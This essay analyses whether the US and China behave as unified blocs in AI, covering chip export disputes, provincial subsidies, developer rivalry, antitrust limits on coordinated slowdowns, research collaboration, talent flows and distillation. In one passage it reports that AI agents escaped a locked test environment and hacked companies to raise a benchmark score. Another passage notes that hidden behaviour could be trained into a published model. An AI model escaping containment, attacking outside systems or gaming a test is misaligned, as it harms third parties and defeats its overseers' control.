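Congress had objected to the H200 policy from the start. On 21 January 2026, six days after the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill on chip exports, despite opposition from a prominent figure in the White House (Roll Call, 2026). The bill, sponsored by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, would write several of Commerce's conditions into law and give Congress more oversight, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Mast also released the licensing data in November, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

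The Megaspeed affair led to several more inquiries. Two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, told Lutnick to preserve his department's records. House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia had influenced the handling of the case, and Mast asked Kessler to appear at a hearing. Lutnick agreed to testify on 10 December before the Senate Banking Committee. At the start of December a Republican senator said that Lutnick was no longer willing, and Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, replied that the committee could compel him. On 2 December a White House official said that Lutnick would still testify, but on another date, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*.

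Members of the president's own party questioned his policy and demanded answers from his cabinet. They had limited power to change it, because a committee vote is only an early step toward a law. But a Chinese company planning to rely on H200s for several years had to allow for Congress blocking further sales.

American developers also answer to the states, which can impose duties that the president opposes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The White House would prefer one light national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive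 order cannot repeal them.

### Central plans and local competition in China

In China, the central government sets targets and the provinces and cities do much of the work. The State Council publishes a plan, such as "AI+", and ministries add guidance for particular industries. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and eight other agencies issued a plan for manufacturing that called for three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. Local officials then decide how to contribute. They have a strong personal reason to try, because promotion depends on visible achievements in the sectors the leadership favours.

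China's local governments also spend their own money on AI. The national AI investment fund has about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces that want a share usually have to commit their own funds. Cities compete for AI companies by offering vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, but Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered up to $1.1 million. Shanghai pays up to 80 percent of the cost of training a model.

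This competition is compatible with a bloc model up to a point, because local officials are competing to do what the central government has asked for. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, which matches Beijing's emphasis on applications. The United States has no mechanism that makes states compete to carry out a federal AI plan, and some states legislate against Washington's wishes.

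The results are harder to predict than the direction. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that provinces kept proposing projects in the same few industries, AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked whether every province had to develop them. Local governments had earlier built too many solar-panel and electric-car factories in the same way. Each project may make sense for the officials who propose it, but the country gets more copies than it can use.

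The central government does divide some of the work among provinces. Since 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission has run "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme that sends computing work from the coast to data centres in western provinces with cheap power and land. One of its eight planned national hubs is in Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with plenty of hydroelectric power but no leading AI developer. American Affairs describes the programme as central planning that forces provinces to specialise, but later says that successful provinces found their roles without instructions from Beijing. Both accounts may be partly true, since Guizhou was trying to attract data centres years before the programme began.

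Guizhou has more than 50 data centres, and American Affairs estimates that their combined AI computing power is equal to that of about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what xAI has at a single site in Memphis. A developer training one large model needs many chips that can exchange data quickly, so it can't easily use chips spread over dozens of buildings with different owners. Adding up all the chips in China therefore overstates what DeepSeek could use for its next model, unless somebody has the authority to bring them together.

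### What Beijing wants from chips

In the short run, Beijing's aim of self-sufficiency in chips conflicts with its aim of having strong AI developers, because developers still want Nvidia's chips. After Trump's announcement in December 2025, the planning commission and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that officials considered allowing imports only for companies that also bought Chinese chips.

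The city of Beijing's voucher scheme is a small example of the same compromise. It refunds 40 percent of the cost of computing power from Chinese-made chips and 30 percent for foreign chips, so it favours domestic products while still subsidising the ones that national officials have told companies to avoid. A developer choosing where to train a model probably cares less about the extra 10 percentage points than about whether the training run will succeed.

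Conflicting aims do not prove that ministries disagree. A single decision-maker who wanted to support both Chinese chipmakers and AI developers might also let in a few American chips and tie them to purchases of Chinese ones. To tell whether ministries disagreed over the H200 decision, an outsider would need to know whether the ministry responsible for chipmakers argued for a stricter limit than officials more concerned with AI developers. No such account has become public.

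*Policy Making in China* (1988), by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, described a system in which authority below the top leaders is fragmented. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other binding orders, and a project that involves both has to be negotiated or referred to higher officials. This gives some reason to expect disputes within the government. In 2009, for example, the press regulator ordered NetEase to stop operating a new version of *World of Warcraft*, and the Ministry of Culture publicly said the regulator had exceeded its authority.

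Xi has since concentrated power in party commissions that he or his closest colleagues lead, including one for science and technology set up in 2023. The commissions were meant to reduce such quarrels and have at least made them less visible. The ministries may still disagree in private. The American dispute over Megaspeed might also have stayed private without the scandal at Nvidia.

### Whether leaders settle the disputes

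Defenders of the bloc model can reply that such disputes are normal in any government, and that when an issue is important enough, the leader decides and the departments follow.

Some American evidence supports treating the government as a single actor. Trump personally decided to allow H200 sales, and Commerce had a rule in force 38 days later. When he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, civilian departments obeyed within days. Even the delay in listing Megaspeed may have followed a presidential policy. Commerce had stopped listing companies of any kind, and Trump defended Lutnick by saying that he "might have delayed" the listing because acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. On this account, the United States had one policy, to protect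 its trade truce with Beijing, and Bessent's allies had lost the argument.

But Trump explained the delay only after it had become a scandal. He also said he understood "both sides" and ruled out dismissing Lutnick, which left the two departments as they were. If the policy had been clear all along, four other parts of the government would have had little reason to keep pressing Commerce for months. It seems more likely that nobody had forced the president to choose. Megaspeed may have looked like a minor enforcement matter, although $4 billion of chips is enough to train frontier models.

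The reply works only for disputes that leaders recognise as important, and they may recognise them late. Officials had urged action against Megaspeed since 2025, according to an Axios report cited by the Hindustan Times, so that disagreement may have lasted longer than the American lead of roughly four to nine months. China decided to let its main developers buy limited numbers of H200s about seven months after Trump's announcement. The government may have delayed deliberately to protect Huawei, or a dispute may have taken that long to reach someone who could settle it, but developers had to wait either way.

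In an emergency both governments would probably decide faster. The American order to suspend access to Anthropic's newest models took effect the same evening. But that order needed only one department, and it lasted 18 days. A year-long joint pause in training would involve the US Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies, as well as several Chinese ministries and the provinces that host China's data centres. Each would have many chances to interpret the pause in its own favour.

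### Predicting the net result

A second reply is that a rival does not need to understand the other government's internal quarrels. Chinese developers want to know how many chips will arrive, and it makes no difference to them whether Lutnick or Bessent prevailed. Economists similarly predict a company's prices without studying its board meetings.

But the net result changed a lot with the quarrels. The number of H200s and comparable AMD chips that Chinese companies could legally buy went from almost none in November 2025 to nearly 880,000 on paper in May 2026. Those chips would have had almost 20 times the computing power of Guizhou's data centres. By late November 2026 the H200s among them were unavailable again, because Nvidia had stopped shipping. An analyst who assumed that the United States wanted to keep China as far behind as possible would have predicted no approvals, while one who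 assumed that it wanted revenue would have predicted something closer to the 3.4 million requested. An analyst could easily find, afterwards, a mixture of the two aims that gives 880,000, but that mixture would not have predicted the change in November.

Averaging over the possibilities does not always help either. Suppose a Chinese developer thinks it equally likely that it will be able to buy 100,000 chips next year or none, depending on who wins the argument in Washington. The average is 50,000, but a data centre built for that many chips would be too small in the first case and empty in the second. The developer would do better to rent capacity abroad, learn to use Huawei's chips, and follow the argument in Washington for signs of which outcome is more likely.

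For slower and larger quantities, such as a country's total computing power over five years, many of these swings may cancel out, in which case the two-player model loses little accuracy. It is much less useful for interpreting particular moves. On Monday 16 November, Commerce announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. On Thursday, Mast's committee published the licensing data, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day. The following Monday, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary. To Beijing, this could look like a pressure campaign planned around a summit. The known facts suggest that the department was under attack from its colleagues and that the committee chairman had his own policy on China. A Chinese official who assumed a single plan would try to work out which concession it was meant to win, even though there may have been no such concession.

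## Competition and cooperation among companies of one country

Developers care a great deal about which company gets the chips or the customers. A bloc model leaves this out because it treats a gain for any developer as a gain for its country.

### The market-share argument

In his letter about the word "China", Oliver Sourbut argued that competition for AI chips is strongest inside each country. Chips are scarce, so a company that buys more leaves fewer for everybody else. But a shortage hurts a company most when its direct competitors have the chips, because its customers can go to them, and most direct competitors are from the same country. For example, Sourbut said that Google and Microsoft care more about each other's chips than about Alibaba's.

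In a hypothetical example, two American companies, A and B, have 50 chips each, and two Chinese companies, C and D, have 10 each. Companies that compete in a market split its customers in proportion to their chips. Company A then obtains 10 more chips.

| Source of A's extra chips | A's share if it competes only with B | A's share if all four compete |
|---|---|---|
| No extra chips | 50% | 41.7% |
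| New production | 54.5% | 46.2% |
| Taken from B | 60% | 50% |
| Taken from C | 54.5% | 50% |

If company A competes only with company B, it gains about twice as much by taking chips from B as by taking them from company C. If all four companies sell to the same customers, A gains the same amount by taking chips from B or C. The argument therefore depends on which companies share a market, and nationality matters only to the extent that it determines this.

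The home markets for chatbots are nearly separate, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, but American and Chinese companies compete elsewhere. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, where its customers could often choose an American model instead, so it has reason to care how many chips Anthropic gets. Anthropic has less reason to worry about MiniMax, because Chinese developers still earn much less. If Chinese models keep winning customers abroad, American companies will have more reason to worry about their Chinese rivals.

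Shared ownership also reduces the rivalry. In 2025 Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic and agreed to supply it with up to a million chips, so it recovers part of what it loses when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alibaba holds a stake in Moonshot.

### Rivalry at home

American developers compete for chips, staff and customers. Larry Ellison, the founder of the cloud company Oracle, said that he and Elon Musk once spent a dinner begging Nvidia's chief executive for more chips. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

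American AI companies also withhold their models from each other. In June 2025 Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools. After SpaceX, which now owns xAI, bought Cursor, another programming tool, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor had already built one of its own models on Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so a customer that an American developer turns away may well go to a Chinese developer.

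Chinese developers compete more on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model for one yuan per million input *tokens* (short pieces of text). ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said afterwards he had not meant to start a price war. Before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan in giveaways to attract people to its Qwen app, and Tencent promised 1 billion for its chatbot.

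Chinese developers also race to publish. In July 2025, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu released major open-weight models within three weeks of each other. Companies that lose this race can still benefit, because they can build on what their competitors have published. Moonshot based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's V3, and Zhipu later adopted a DeepSeek method for handling long texts. Chinese developers are therefore more likely to gain from each other's success in research than in sales.

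Chinese officials worry that such competition goes too far. They call it *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning that companies compete ever harder without making progress. The Politburo warned against it in July 2024, and since October 2025 a revised law has barred online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. The campaign is mainly about solar panels, electric cars and food delivery, but in February 2026 the market regulator also warned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other platform companies about their holiday promotions. China's leaders evidently don't believe that their companies' individual gains add up to a gain for the country.

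### Calls for a slower pace

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of competing American developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research.

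Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories of an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 and listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among them. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask for a change of pace now, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

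The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The economists Fudenberg and Koh have built a formal model of pacing. Developers who gained from each other's success could slow down alone without much fear of the others, which is the important point for a bloc model.

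Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
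3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the proposal too, but Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, since nobody will buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*).

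A slowdown also affects competitors unequally, because the leader stays ahead if all developers slow down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the American race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. This is a fair reason to distrust Amodei's motives, but it explains less about OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company was, by Karpf's account, losing ground to Anthropic.

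### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts won't consider any justification for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause could count as one.

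The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses on its own is legally safe because it has agreed to nothing, but its competitors then overtake it. A formal agreement among companies to pause carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and trigger the pauses. Felstead considered this easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

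Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. However, according to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. An AI company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

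On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed the first suit, against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI company and Google. They claimed that the public replies of 12 September were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they did not object to any company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement, and three executives publicly endorsing a competitor's essay may not amount to one.

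Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep out new ones. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for work on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, developers can probably exchange technical information about threats and weaknesses, as companies already do in cybersecurity, but talks about release dates or the pace of research are much riskier.

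Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The US government could therefore make its developers coordinate their pace, but for now its antitrust law pushes them to act separately.

### What the developers have done together

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would be modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan relayed a report by The Information that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked support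 inside the administration (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They now hope to start by early 2027.

Companies have made other commitments through governments. On 9 November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and three other companies signed a text in Paris on evaluating models and being able to shut them off. The text has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On 3 December, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

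None of this is an agreement to slow down. Anthropic decided alone to delay the start of training its next model by six weeks. On 30 November Amodei suggested a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Leaders of both companies were again asking for common rules, eleven weeks after the first essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws in that time.

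### Chinese counterparts

Chinese developers have made joint promises too. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models and to be open about safety, but did not promise to limit their pace. Their employees do not seem to have published a letter like "Pacing the Frontier". The employees may be less worried, or may see little point in slowing down while their companies are behind. Public petitions to the government are also riskier in China.

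Amodei's plan also gave them little reason to join, because he wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and its lead while slowing down. China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Chinese companies cooperate more easily when they don't sell the same thing. In July 2025 the model developer StepFun formed an alliance with Huawei and several other chipmakers to make Chinese models run better on Chinese chips. Each gains customers if the others succeed. Competitors who want to limit output can face legal trouble in China too. In January 2026 the market regulator reportedly warned makers of polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels, not to agree on production or prices, even though Beijing wanted to reduce overcapacity.

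### Losing to a compatriot

A developer might accept losses to a compatriot more readily than losses to a foreign company. Amodei (2026) says this almost outright in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He has also said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That refusal is better evidence of his preference than an essay, though it also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to distil Claude. Amodei divides countries into democracies and autocracies, so a British or French developer would be on the American side. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but a belief can guide a company even if the arguments for it are weak.

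OpenAI's history suggests that American AI companies should not be treated as a single bloc. In May 2015, while planning the company, Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good if Google, an American company, were not first. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, and does not mention the project's nationality.

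Even a sincere preference for compatriots would not meet the condition. A developer may want most of all to win, and still prefer an American winner to a Chinese one if it cannot win itself. Such a developer would help its domestic rivals when doing so requires little sacrifice and hurts foreign ones. This fits well with Bloomberg's report in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about Chinese attempts to distil their models. The developer would give its own chips or researchers to a domestic rival only once it no longer expected to win, and none of the leading American companies seems to have reached that point.

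## Research, people, chips and models that cross the border

A developer that wants its own country to win may still be unable to keep its gains at home. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and American start-ups now build products on the Kimi models his company publishes. A bloc model fits such cases poorly because it assumes that money, chips, staff and research move mostly within each country. Researchers can test that assumption by counting papers, degrees and products, but the counts do not all support the same conclusion.

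### Joint papers

American and Chinese researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, according to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States*. The next most productive pair, the United States and Britain, wrote 3,560. But the number of joint US–Chinese papers rose by only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, the smallest increase since 2010, Stanford reported in the following edition of its AI Index.

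Later studies found that collaboration peaked in 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped collaboration in 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and called the years since 2022 a phase of "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang's *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) describes two clusters of collaborators, one around each country. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found the same peak year for critical technologies in general, though its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* adds that the United States is still China's largest research partner. The clusters are also unequal. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) reports that the United States had significant AI research links with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021, while China had them with 17, mainly neighbours and allies.

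Collaboration has held up better at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the December 2025 conference had authors from institutions in both countries. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports 134 of 4,497 for the year before. The number of joint papers rose slightly, but their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

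The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall simply because its researchers publish more domestic papers. Suppose Chinese researchers write 100 papers, 25 with foreigners, and some years later write 200, 30 with foreigners. They now collaborate with foreigners more, but the share has dropped from 25 to 15 percent. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain much of the decline in China's international collaboration. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If restrictions on sensitive technology were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology.

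This is good evidence against narrow technology controls as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against broader deterrents, because visa delays, pandemic border closures and criminal cases against Chinese-born scientists could have discouraged psychologists as well as engineers. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

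It is also hard to say what level of collaboration would count as high. Low (2025) relays a finding by the research company alphaXiv that since 2018 Americans and Chinese have done more joint research than any other two nations. But the two countries produce the most AI research, so they could easily hold that record even if each worked mostly alone. The Economist estimates that 37 percent of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. If co-authors had paired up at random, about 24 percent of two-author papers would have been US-Chinese, but the real figure for all papers was under 3 percent. Random pairing is an unfair baseline because people mostly write papers with colleagues nearby. It would be fairer to compare how often Stanford researchers write with researchers at Tsinghua and at MIT. Still, the gap is so large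 that researchers in both countries almost certainly work mostly with others at home.

### The NeurIPS ban

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS nearly cut many of these ties by mistake. Until then they had barred only people and organisations on a Treasury list aimed mostly at militants and drug traffickers. On 23 March they published a handbook that linked to a much broader database of entities under American sanctions, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. Researchers at any of those entities, and apparently their co-authors elsewhere, could no longer submit papers.

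The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, said it would stop funding members' trips to NeurIPS. Soon afterwards, on 27 March, the organisers withdrew the rule and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to Baptista. The association still refused to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work, according to The Wire China, and one former NeurIPS area chair said many of his peers had decided not to submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect".

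American officials had not asked for this ban, and American law did not require it. A private foundation imposed it after misreading its legal duties, and a Chinese association responded as if it were a hostile policy. The affected researchers did not behave like members of either bloc. One at a Chinese university could not decide whether to submit, because his co-authors worked for institutions in several regions and faced different risks.

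### Where researchers train and work

The best-known data on AI researchers come from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank. It sampled authors at NeurIPS 2019 and used the country of each person's first degree as a rough stand-in for nationality. It repeated the exercise for 2022, and The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines these results with figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

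| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| Of those, now in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those at US institutions, first degree from China | 27% | 38% | 35% |

The rise in Chinese authors partly reflects who goes to NeurIPS. The Economist points out that a Chinese scientist may need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in secretive companies that publish less. These differences would inflate the Chinese share of authors in 2025, but they are less able to explain why Chinese graduates increasingly stay in China.

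Most Chinese researchers who had already moved to the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three worked elsewhere. Earlier retention was similar. The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

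Both trends can be true because the first concerns newcomers and the second concerns people who settled years ago. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers of all nationalities now move to the United States than in 2017. The number fell by 80 percent in the last year alone, so about half of the total drop came in that year. If few people arrive, the settled group will age and shrink even if its members stay. The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China also rose, from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

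For now, American developers depend heavily on people who grew up in China. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one Chinese degree. A bloc model can still count OpenAI as American, because an engineer in San Francisco improves her employer's AI models. But this dependence means that a hostile policy can harm the country that adopts it. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said that Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" was about 40 percent of the reason, according to *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins*. Because Google DeepMind is also American-owned, a model with one player per country would not include Anthropic's loss.

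### DeepSeek's authors

The staff of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, show how far China can now manage without American training. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 paper of April 2026. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5 percent) had never worked or studied at an institution outside China.

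Another 80 researchers had an American affiliation at some point. They are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. Johnston and Zegart's first study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of the DeepSeek contributors with American ties had spent only a year in the United States.

The Economist makes the stronger claim that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. Both this and the Hoover figures can be true, because a visiting researcher gains an affiliation without a degree, and the two groups of "core" people are probably not the same. The lack of foreign degrees doesn't show that DeepSeek gained nothing from American universities, since its researchers could also read everything those universities published.

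Johnston and Zegart describe two problems for American policy: Chinese researchers who train in the United States and leave, and those who never come. A researcher who joins DeepSeek after five years at Stanford brings knowledge across the border, so the two countries' capabilities rise together, while one who joins straight from a Chinese university brings none. As researchers trained only in China become more common, and as Beijing requires some of its best people to get approval before travelling, the bloc model describes the people who build AI more accurately.

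### American products on Chinese models

American cloud companies offer Chinese models to their customers. Microsoft, a long-standing investor in OpenAI, offers DeepSeek's R1 on its Azure cloud service. In October 2026 Amazon made Zhipu's GLM-5.3 generally available on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, according to Global Times. Neither company has much reason to care which country a model comes from, as long as customers run the model in that company's data centres.

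The customers care about price. In the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for its flagship, Claude Opus 5.5. A company with millions of simple questions to process can save a great deal by sending them to the cheaper model, even if it keeps Claude for the difficult work. Sheehan and Zhuang add that American start-ups often choose Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen because no closed American model matches their combination of performance and cost.

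American developers have learned from Chinese models too. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the work, that a team at Meta had used Qwen and other models to train a system code-named Avocado. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), WIRED found Meta's open-weight Llama models at the centre of more than 100 NeurIPS papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen in more than 60 by American authors. Counts of joint papers understate this exchange of ideas, because researchers can build on each other's work without writing a paper together.

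DeepSeek paid to train R1 but lets anyone use it commercially for free. When an American company uses the model through Microsoft, Microsoft earns money by renting out the computers, and its customer gets a cheaper product. DeepSeek gains reputation, and perhaps staff and later customers. Much of the benefit of a Chinese investment has therefore gone to Americans, which the fourth condition says should not happen.

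### The order to remove DeepSeek

The US government has tried to limit these ties within its own agencies. A Department of Energy notice of 27 October 2026 said that the Department of Homeland Security had told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems and stop buying them. The stated reasons included risks to supply chains and data security. The order applies only to federal civilian agencies, so Microsoft can still sell access to R1 to everyone else.

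How much the order protects an agency depends on how the agency would have used the model. Typing a question into DeepSeek's own app sends it to the company, which Chinese intelligence officers can ask for help, but running a downloaded copy in an American data centre sends DeepSeek nothing. The developer could still have trained hidden behaviour into the model before publishing it. The government does not always trust American developers either. American judges raised a similar worry about Claude when they upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic.

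In the same month, the American government shut out one Chinese developer and an American cloud company began selling another Chinese developer's model. By volume of use, the sale may well matter more than the government's order, but an analysis that treats each country as one bloc could count the order as United States policy and the sale as an exception.

Other American companies made agreements that autumn. On 5 October Qualcomm, an American chip designer, and Huawei announced a multi-year deal to license each other's patents in 5G, computing, AI and networking, though Huawei has been on the American Entity List since 2019. The Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software, accepted new projects from OpenAI and Alibaba into its foundation for AI agents. Common technical standards could let Chinese and American agents work together regardless of relations between the two governments.

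### The distillation dispute

Distillation also moves capabilities across the border, but without the consent of the developer whose model is copied. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. Anthropic published the most detailed accusation so far in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

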